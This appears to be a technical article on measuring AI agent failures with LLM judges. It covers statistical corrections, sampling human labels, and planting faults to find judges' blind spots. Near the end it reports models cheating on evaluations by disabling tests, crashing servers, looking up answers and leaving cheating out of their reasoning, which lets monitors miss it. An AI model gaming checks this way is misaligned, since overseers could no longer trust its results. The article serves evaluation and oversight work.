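(0.235 + 0.964 − 1) / (0.700 + 0.964 − 1) ≈ 30%

This is the true rate. With the same-view labels, it is

(0.235 + 0.968 − 1) / (0.933 + 0.968 − 1) ≈ 22.5%

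The second calculation recovers the 45 visible failures but leaves out the 15 hidden ones. Its estimate is slightly further from the truth than the uncorrected 23.5%. The formula corrects the judge's errors relative to whatever labels the team supplies, so it can't recover failures that the labels missed.

The denominator is the judge's flag rate on failed runs minus its flag rate on sound ones. If the judge's view hides every failure, the two rates are equal, so the denominator is zero and the formula gives no estimate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch in which the judge flagged nothing, so no reweighting of its verdicts could recover the true rate.

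The correction can change published scores a great deal. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge tends to overrate models below a certain true accuracy and underrate models above it. For the main judge in *MM-ToolSandBox*, that threshold is about 12%, based on the published counts. The correction therefore leaves Qwen 3.5-4B's reported success rate of 11.6% almost unchanged but raises Claude 4.5 Opus's from 48.8% to about 65%. This assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates for every agent, which is hard to check with 20 labelled runs for each of five agent set-ups. But the benchmark's main finding, that even the best model succeeds less than half of the time, may be due in large part to a strict judge. Ma and colleagues advise reading their scores as lower bounds.

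### Uncertainty from small label sets

Sensitivity and specificity are estimates too. In the example, the full-view recall of 70% comes from 60 failed runs, so the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 57% to 80%. Lee and colleagues carry this uncertainty through to the corrected rate. Its variance is approximately

[ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² c(1 − c)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ] / (s + c − 1)²

where n is the number of runs the judge grades, m₀ the number of labelled sound runs and m₁ the number of labelled failures. They then adjust the interval slightly for small samples. Running the judge on more transcripts shrinks only the first term, so once n is large, the precision depends on the human labels.

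Suppose the team uses its 200 labelled runs to correct the judge's flag rate on 5,000 new runs of the same kind, and the judge again flags 23.5%. Lee and colleagues' method gives these 95% intervals for the two corrected rates:

| Estimate | Failure rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's flag rate, uncorrected | 23.5% | 22% to 25% |
| Corrected with same-view labels | 22.5% | 19% to 26% |
| Corrected with full-view labels | 30% | 24% to 37% |

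Only the widest interval contains the true rate of 30%. The same-view interval is narrower because the judge looks more accurate against same-view labels, so a reader comparing the last two rows could easily mistake it for the better measurement.

If the team had ignored the judge and reported the failure rate among its 200 labelled runs, it would have got 30%, give or take 6 points, which is about as precise as the corrected rate from 5,000 verdicts. Lee and colleagues found something similar with real judges. On Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two responses, none of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the corrected estimate to beat using the human labels alone. On AlpacaEval, another benchmark, a judge was accurate enough.

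Other estimators give more precise results from the same labels. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested one called PPI++. It starts with the failure rate among the labelled runs, then raises it if the judge flags a larger share of the unlabelled runs than of the labelled ones, or lowers it if the judge flags a smaller share. In the example, this would narrow the margin from more than 6 points to about 4.5.

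The number of labels needed depends heavily on the case. In an example from Lee and colleagues, about 200 labels narrow the interval to 10 points. Their judge accepts 90% of correct answers, 30% of incorrect ones, and 30% of answers overall. That overall rate is what we would expect if every answer were wrong, so the estimated accuracy is zero and the interval can't extend any lower. If the same judge accepted half of the answers, their formula would give an interval about 21 points wide with the same 200 labels.

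These calculations also treat every labelled run as independent. Five attempts at each of 40 tasks give less information than single attempts at 200 tasks, because a confusing task may mislead the judge all five times. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had a similar problem when estimating how often reviewers of the same scientific paper made the same point. It calculated its intervals by repeatedly resampling whole papers, along with all their pairs of comments. A team testing agents can resample whole tasks in the same way.

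### Using the labels for another model

Labels are expensive, so teams would like to measure a judge's error rates once and use them for every model. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen correction remains valid when the true failure rate changes, provided the rates at which the judge flags failed runs and sound runs both stay the same.

A shortened view makes that condition doubtful, because the judge's recall depends on how many of the failures the view hides. In the example, the view hid a quarter of the first model's failures. Suppose a second model also fails 30% of its runs, but the view hides half of its failures, perhaps because it skips checks more often and makes fewer visible mistakes. Per 1,000 runs, the judge flags 140 of the 150 visible failures, none of the 150 hidden ones and 25 sound runs, for a flag rate of 16.5%. Correcting this with the judge's error rates on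 the first model gives an estimated failure rate of about 19%. The second model therefore looks 11 points better than the first, although both fail equally often, because the view hides more of its failures.

Fiedler found that a real biology comparison put the wrong model ahead when it used the same judge error rates for both models, with an interval that appeared to rule out the right answer. Two judges graded Gemma 3 12B's and Qwen 2.5 7B's answers to multiple-choice questions. Fiedler summarises each judge's quality as J, the denominator of the correction. In biology, the judge Mistral Large had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Dividing by 0.09 multiplies any error in the numerator about elevenfold.

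The safest course is to label some runs from every model in the comparison. Fiedler suggests reporting J for each model and the difference in J between models, each with an interval. Sharing labels between models requires that the interval for the difference include zero, but this doesn't prove that sharing is safe, since a small sample can easily miss a real difference.

### Which runs people should read

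Nam and colleagues had three annotators read, in full, all 27 of one agent's runs that their main judge had labelled as plausible answers without the required evidence. All three annotators agreed with the judge on 25 of the runs, which is good evidence that the judge's flags are usually right. Nam and colleagues note that this check can't show how often the judge misses this kind of failure, because nobody reread the runs that had received other labels.

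A sampling plan therefore has to include runs that the judge passed:

1. Divide the runs by model and by verdict, then choose runs at random from each group. Examples that someone happened to save may be unusually easy or hard to grade, and *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) warns that error rates from such a convenience sample can distort the correction.
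2. Mix the groups together and hide the judge's verdicts from the graders.
3. Ask each grader for a verdict on the judge's view, then for a second verdict on the full record, including the final state of the system where possible.
4. Give some runs to a second grader. The correction treats human labels as the truth, but even the *MM-ToolSandBox* experts disagreed with each other on about 11% of runs.
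5. Weight each group by its real size before calculating anything.

Applied to one model's 5,000 runs, of which the judge flagged 1,175, the full-view labels might come out like this:

| | All runs | Runs read | Failures found | Estimated failures in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,175 | 100 | 89 | 1,046 |
| Passed | 3,825 | 200 | 24 | 459 |
| Total | 5,000 | 300 | 113 | 1,505 |

The estimated failure rate is 1,505 out of 5,000, or 30%, and failure recall is 1,046 out of 1,505, or about 70%. Without the weights, the team would calculate a failure rate of 38% and a recall of 79%, because it read a much larger share of the flagged runs than of the passed ones. Because the team has labels from both groups, it doesn't need the Rogan-Gladen formula.

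The margin of error on the failure rate is just under 4 percentage points. About 85% of the variance comes from the passed runs, so the team should mostly read more of those if it continues. It can also read more of the passed runs that seem more likely to contain hidden failures, such as those with heavily shortened tool results, as long as it treats them as a separate group with its own weight.

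Rare failures are much harder to measure. If 0.1% of runs fail and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of sound ones, about half of its flags are false. The team would need thousands of labelled sound runs to estimate such a low false-alarm rate. Missed failures are no easier to measure. If people read 200 of the 3,825 passed runs and find no failures, the true failure rate among the passed runs could still be as high as 1.5%, or about 57 runs. That rate may be acceptable for clumsy replies, but probably not for unauthorised refunds.

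## Testing for failures the judge misses

A team that finds too few failures by reading real runs can create some by editing correct ones. It takes a run known to be correct, changes one thing so that the run should fail, and checks whether the judge flags it. Software engineers have checked their test suites this way since the 1970s, by inserting bugs into working programs and counting how many the tests catch.

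Because the team planted the fault, it knows which runs are faulty without asking human graders. It also has the original run, which is identical except for the fault. If the judge flags both runs, it wasn't reacting to the fault.

### Six faults on a support desk

Mohammadi built the support desk in *trajectory-judge* for this kind of test. The scripted agent handled six kinds of refund request, including full refunds, refunds minus a restocking fee, and requests about somebody else's order. After each one-step edit, Mohammadi replayed the tool calls so every tool result was one the desk would really return. The payment tool pays out even if nobody has checked eligibility, as a real one might. The test set had 400 runs: 100 clean runs and 50 with each of six faults.

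The same small open model, Qwen2.5 14B, graded the runs in two set-ups. The reply-only judge decided whether the reply resolved the request, while the step-checking judge read the whole run and compared each step with the procedure. Paired discrimination is again the flag rate on faulty runs minus the flag rate on their clean originals.

| Planted fault | Changes the reply? | Reply-only judge: flagged | Reply-only judge: paired discrimination | Step-checking judge: flagged | Step-checking judge: paired discrimination |
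|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | no | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Looks up the policy for an invented product | no | 34% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Skips the eligibility check | no | 74% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Refunds an unauthorised amount | no | 76% | 0 | 100% | +1.00 |
| Stops before resolving the case | yes | 100% | +0.66 | 96% | +0.96 |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | yes | 50% | +0.16 | 18% | +0.18 |

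The reply-only judge could not detect skipped checks or wrong amounts, because those faults leave no trace in what it reads. It flagged about three quarters of the runs with these faults, but it flagged the clean originals just as often. Without the clean runs, those flags would have looked like detections. The judge's verdicts depended on the kind of request. It flagged 13 of the 17 clean full refunds, but none of the 50 clean runs in which the agent had escalated an expired, non-refundable or wrong-customer request. An agent can skip the check before a payment only where a refund is due, so this fault appeared in runs that the judge already tended to flag. When Mohammadi repeated the test on a newer version of the software that runs the model, the flag rates for the first four faults fell to between 20% and 26%, but paired discrimination was still zero.

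Splitting the faults by severity would not have exposed the problem. The reply-only judge flagged 84% of the faults that led to the wrong refund or a missing escalation, and 45% of the others, so it seemed good at catching serious faults. But more than half of its flags on the serious faults were on runs whose reply was identical to the clean run's reply. Paired discrimination was +0.39 for the serious faults and +0.05 for the rest, and all of the discrimination came from the two faults that change the reply.

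The step-checking judge flagged all 200 faults that left the reply unchanged and none of the 100 clean runs. With so few clean runs, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3.6%. At that rate, if 5% of real runs were faulty, only about 55% of its flags would be correct.

### Separating the view from the instruction

The two judges read different things, but they also had different instructions. Mohammadi therefore tested all four combinations, which MultiChallenge's comparison of histories and written questions did not do. These are the paired discrimination scores on the four faults that leave the reply unchanged:

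| | Told to judge the reply | Told to check each step |
|---|---|---|
| Reads only the request and reply | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| Reads every step | +0.69 | +1.00 |

The judge could not detect these faults without seeing the steps, whatever its instructions. When it could see them, its instructions also affected how many faults it caught. When told to judge only the reply, it still caught every skipped check and wrong amount, but only 32 of the 50 lookups for invented products and 6 of the 50 repeated order lookups. A designer who shows the judge tool calls should therefore check that its instructions cover them.

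Even the full view and the stricter instruction did little to help the judge catch invented promises. Mohammadi had added one of four sentences to the end of an otherwise correct reply, such as "I have also cancelled the subscription linked to this order." No tool result mentions a subscription, but the judge went through all six steps, concluded that the agent had followed the procedure, and passed the run with a stated confidence of 92%.

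The judge caught all eight replies that promised a voucher, but only one of the 42 with the other three sentences. In nearly all its explanations for the missed cases, it discussed the reply, and in at least 11 it mentioned the invented promise and accepted it. Taking a majority vote over three samples tripled the cost without helping, because in most of the missed cases none of the samples flagged the run. A separate judge that has to find a tool result for every claim in the reply might do better, but Mohammadi didn't test one.

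These results come from one simulated desk and two small models running on a local computer, and one of the models flagged nearly everything. Only the reply-only judge's zeros are certain to hold for other models.

### Six judges of medical agents

A later study, *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026), suggests that the main pattern holds beyond one desk or model. Ghafouri planted 416 faults in runs by agents that look up patient records and place medical orders. The eight types of fault included acting on the wrong patient, ordering ten times the right dose, and skipping a laboratory check. Six open-weight judges graded the faulty runs and their clean originals. The table gives the judges' average results when they were told to examine each step.

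| What the judge read | Paired discrimination, answer unchanged | Paired discrimination, answer changed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| The same plus tool calls | +0.46 | +0.16 | 39% |
| The same plus the record system's responses | +0.81 | +0.68 | 7% |
| The same plus the agent's reasoning | +0.81 | +0.59 | 6% |

The second column of scores shows that the judge can receive an answer containing a fault and still be unable to detect it. If the agent misreports a laboratory value, the wrong number appears in the answer, but the judge has nothing to compare it with unless it also receives the record. A designer therefore has to check that the judge is given the evidence against a claim as well as the claim.

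Misreported values remained the hardest faults to catch. Paired discrimination for them was only +0.45 when the judges saw the full run, and 0.18 higher when they didn't see the agent's reasoning. Ghafouri reviewed 40 verdicts in which a judge had called a run safe. In nine, the judge acknowledged that the reported value contradicted the record but didn't treat this as a reason to fail the run, as had happened with some of the invented promises.

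Combining all six judges raised paired discrimination only slightly, from +0.81 for the best single judge to about +0.85. Adding a program that checks fixed rules helped much more, because it caught faults the judges missed. A majority of the judges caught 87% of the faults and the program caught 71%, but together they caught 97%. The benchmark's own grader passed all 38 runs that skipped a laboratory check. The tasks were short and each run had only one fault, so real failures may be harder to catch.

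### Natural failures can look different

Mohammadi also had Qwen2.5 14B handle 60 refund requests itself, with no planted faults. A program that checks the procedure found 13 failures, and both judges then graded all 60 runs.

| | Failures flagged (of 13) | Other runs flagged (of 47) | Difference between the two rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply-only judge | 11 | 18 | 46 points |
| Step-checking judge | 6 | 4 | 38 points |

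The step-checking judge, the one that had done much better on planted faults, missed seven of the 13 natural failures. In all 13, the agent had stopped too early, which often shows in the reply. All 50 planted early stops ended with a message saying that the agent was looking into the request, and the judge caught 44 of them. In the seven natural failures it missed, the agent looked up the order and then wrote as if it had resolved the case.

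There are too few failures here to say which judge is better. The same model was agent and judge, and the program that supplied the labels can't detect invented promises or unnecessary lookups, so some of the apparent false alarms may be real faults. All four of the step-checking judge's apparent false alarms were on runs in which the agent had repeated a call. But the results do show that a judge can do well on a planted fault and miss a natural version of it.

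### A deployed judge whose warnings went nowhere

*Catching One in Five* tests the judge of a deployed agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. The test conversations had five to nine user turns. An LLM judge scored each conversation, a separate gate decided whether it passed, and people read the conversations and tool calls in full. In one batch, people found nine recurring problems, and the automated system had caught two of them. In another, the gate passed all 100 conversations, but people confirmed 23 defects.

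Many of the missed problems involved more than one turn. One user asks for the total for a flat white, asks two questions about coffee, and then says "just confirm my order". That order was proposed three turns earlier, and the agent may have since lost it or changed its price without saying so. Another user mentions a dairy allergy after filling the cart, then asks to confirm the order anyway. A judge that scores the latest reply in isolation can't compare it with the earlier proposal or the cart. The paper rates the judge's ability to catch an invented statistic or a reply in the wrong language as medium, and its ability to catch a lost reference to an earlier proposal as close to zero. These ratings are rough, and the paper doesn't give a catch rate for each type of defect.

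The judge's notes suggest it noticed many of these problems anyway. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote a note about a suspected bug in 125, and 114 of the notes concerned the cart or order confirmation. But it could score only intent, brand voice and personalisation. It marked 113 of the 114 as brand-voice problems, and the gate used none of the three scores. A conversation could fail only if the agent crashed, gave no response, or broke a fixed rule.

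The zero is therefore a result of the whole grading system, and showing the judge more context wouldn't have changed it on its own. The paper recommends showing the judge how the cart and other records change between turns, adding categories for these defects, and connecting the scores to the gate, but it doesn't test any of these changes.

The results come from a single deployment, and the test conversations contained more complicated cases than ordinary traffic would. Human annotators also missed defects. When two of them read the same 80 conversations, one reported defects in 15 and the other in 9, including 8 that both reported. They disagreed on another 8, and 7 of those had a real defect that one of them had missed.

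### What full records revealed behind the scores

Final scores can hide failures even when a program checks the outcome. In τ-bench, the predecessor of the tau2-bench that Im used, agents handle similar airline and shop requests and pass mostly by leaving the database in the right state. In *Beyond Task Completion*, Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026) had GPT-5 read the full transcripts along with the policy. They then recalculated the success rates, counting a success only if the agent had also followed the policy, reported facts and its own actions accurately, respected the user's wishes and answered their questions.

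| Model | Shop: original success rate | Shop: after the extra checks | Airline: original success rate | Airline: after the extra checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Between 27% and 78% of the runs originally counted as successes failed at least one check, depending on the model and domain. Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the shop tasks before the checks were applied and lower afterwards. All violations count equally, so an unanswered question disqualifies a run just as an unauthorised refund does.

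Cao and colleagues read all 131 airline successes that the judge had flagged and confirmed 94% to 95% of the flags for each model. Because they checked flagged runs, as Nam and colleagues did, their results can't show how many violations the judge missed. GPT-5 also graded its own runs, which may have worked in its favour.

Some agents get a passing score by cheating. Hamin and Edelman describe how CAISI, the AI centre at the US standards institute NIST, searched its old evaluation transcripts for such cases. The percentages of cheating they report are lower bounds, because the search may have missed some.

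| Benchmark | How models cheated | Share of runs solved by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | finding answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | looking up newer versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software bugs) | disabling checks so that the tests passed | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version (known vulnerabilities) | flooding a server until it crashed | 4.8% |

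On one CVE-Bench task, GPT-4o had to exploit a specific flaw to put a server into an endless loop. It sent the server endless random data instead. The server stopped responding, which was all the scoring program checked. CAISI found that several models had exploited the same loopholes, and that failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successful ones.

In the search described in CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025), three reviewer models read the system prompt, messages, tool calls and tool results, along with the original score and the intended solution. People then checked every successful case that CAISI reported. NIST says that including the intended solution made the reviewers more reliable, presumably because they could compare it with what the model did. Here, the judge needs information that the tested model must not have.

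UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that newer models also cheat, and that every model tested tried to at least some of the time. When asked afterwards, models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time, and they often hadn't mentioned it in their reasoning, so a judge that relies on the agent's own account would miss many cases. UK AISI used a monitor that read both reasoning and actions, and estimated how much cheating it missed by testing it on examples that people had found by hand.

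A low score can also mislead. In a study of 6,390 transcripts, UK AISI had nine models attempt 71 hacking puzzles ten times each. One model, B4, refused to engage with the puzzle in about 30% of its attempts. Those transcripts ran to around 800 messages, and 95% of the model's messages were versions of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that", usually entered into the tool for submitting answers. These attempts counted as failures in the pass rate, although they didn't show whether B4 could solve the puzzles.

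The researchers first noticed the refusals while reading a sample of failed runs. A plot of transcript lengths then showed how common they were. Some other models made a real attempt, then gave up and wrote long farewell messages instead of calling tools. It is less certain how common these softer refusals were, because the automated scans that followed checked messages one at a time and covered only some of the transcripts.

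### A test for a new judge

A team can combine planted faults with full reading in six steps:

1. *Collect clean runs.* Use real agent runs where possible, because scripted ones are unusually uniform. Ghafouri accepted a run as clean only if it passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter program.
2. *Plant one fault in each copy.* Take the faults from past incidents, the written procedure and failures that people have found by reading. Replay the tool calls after the change so that later results still fit, and look for accidental clues. In 75 of Mohammadi's faulty runs, the reply stated the authorised amount although the agent had refunded a different one.
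3. *Add harmless edits.* Reordering the fields in a tool call should not change the verdict. If it does, the judge may be reacting to the editing.
4. *Compare the two views before calling the judge.* If the text is identical, the judge can't detect the fault. If it differs, check that the view also contains the evidence needed to recognise the fault.
5. *Grade both versions separately.* Send them through the whole system, including any gate that decides the final result, and don't tell the judge that they are a pair.
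6. *Read a random sample of passed real runs in full.* Choose them with the sampling plan from the previous section. Turn every new kind of failure into a planted fault for the next test.

For each type of fault, the team counts the pairs in which the judge flags only the faulty version (b₁₀) and those in which it flags only the clean one (b₀₁). With n pairs, paired discrimination is

Δ = (b₁₀ − b₀₁) / n

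If the judge flags only the faulty version in 30 of 50 pairs and only the clean version in 2, Δ is +0.56, with a margin of error of about 0.16. Fifty pairs are therefore enough to find a large blind spot, but not to choose between two similar judges. If one clean run serves as the original for several faults, those pairs aren't independent, so the margin of error for the combined score should account for that.

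A judge may flag a faulty run for an unrelated reason, so its reasons need checking too. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) plants outdated clauses and counts a catch only if the judge gives the right reason. It counts any objection to the matching correct answer as a false alarm.

Invented results for three faults show how the team might respond:

| Fault | Evidence in the view? | Faulty versions flagged | Clean versions flagged | Paired discrimination | What to change |
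|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped eligibility check | no | 40% | 40% | 0 | add the tool calls, or check them with a program |
| Invented promise | yes | 20% | 4% | +0.16 | ask a separate question about the claims in the reply |
| Reply in the wrong tone | yes | 90% | 60% | +0.30 | clarify the criterion, since the judge flags too many sound replies |

Someone who saw only the flag rates on faulty runs would start with the invented promise and might leave the tone criterion alone.

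The planted set also has far more failures than real traffic, so the judge's overall accuracy and the share of its flags that are correct don't carry over. Ghafouri's strongest judge caught most planted faults with few false alarms, but if only 1% of runs were faulty, about three quarters of its warnings would be wrong. The team needs its audit of real runs to estimate how common each failure is and to find failures it didn't think to plant. After Mohammadi's 60 natural runs, for instance, the next planted set should include an agent that looks up the order, does nothing more, and tells the customer the matter is settled.
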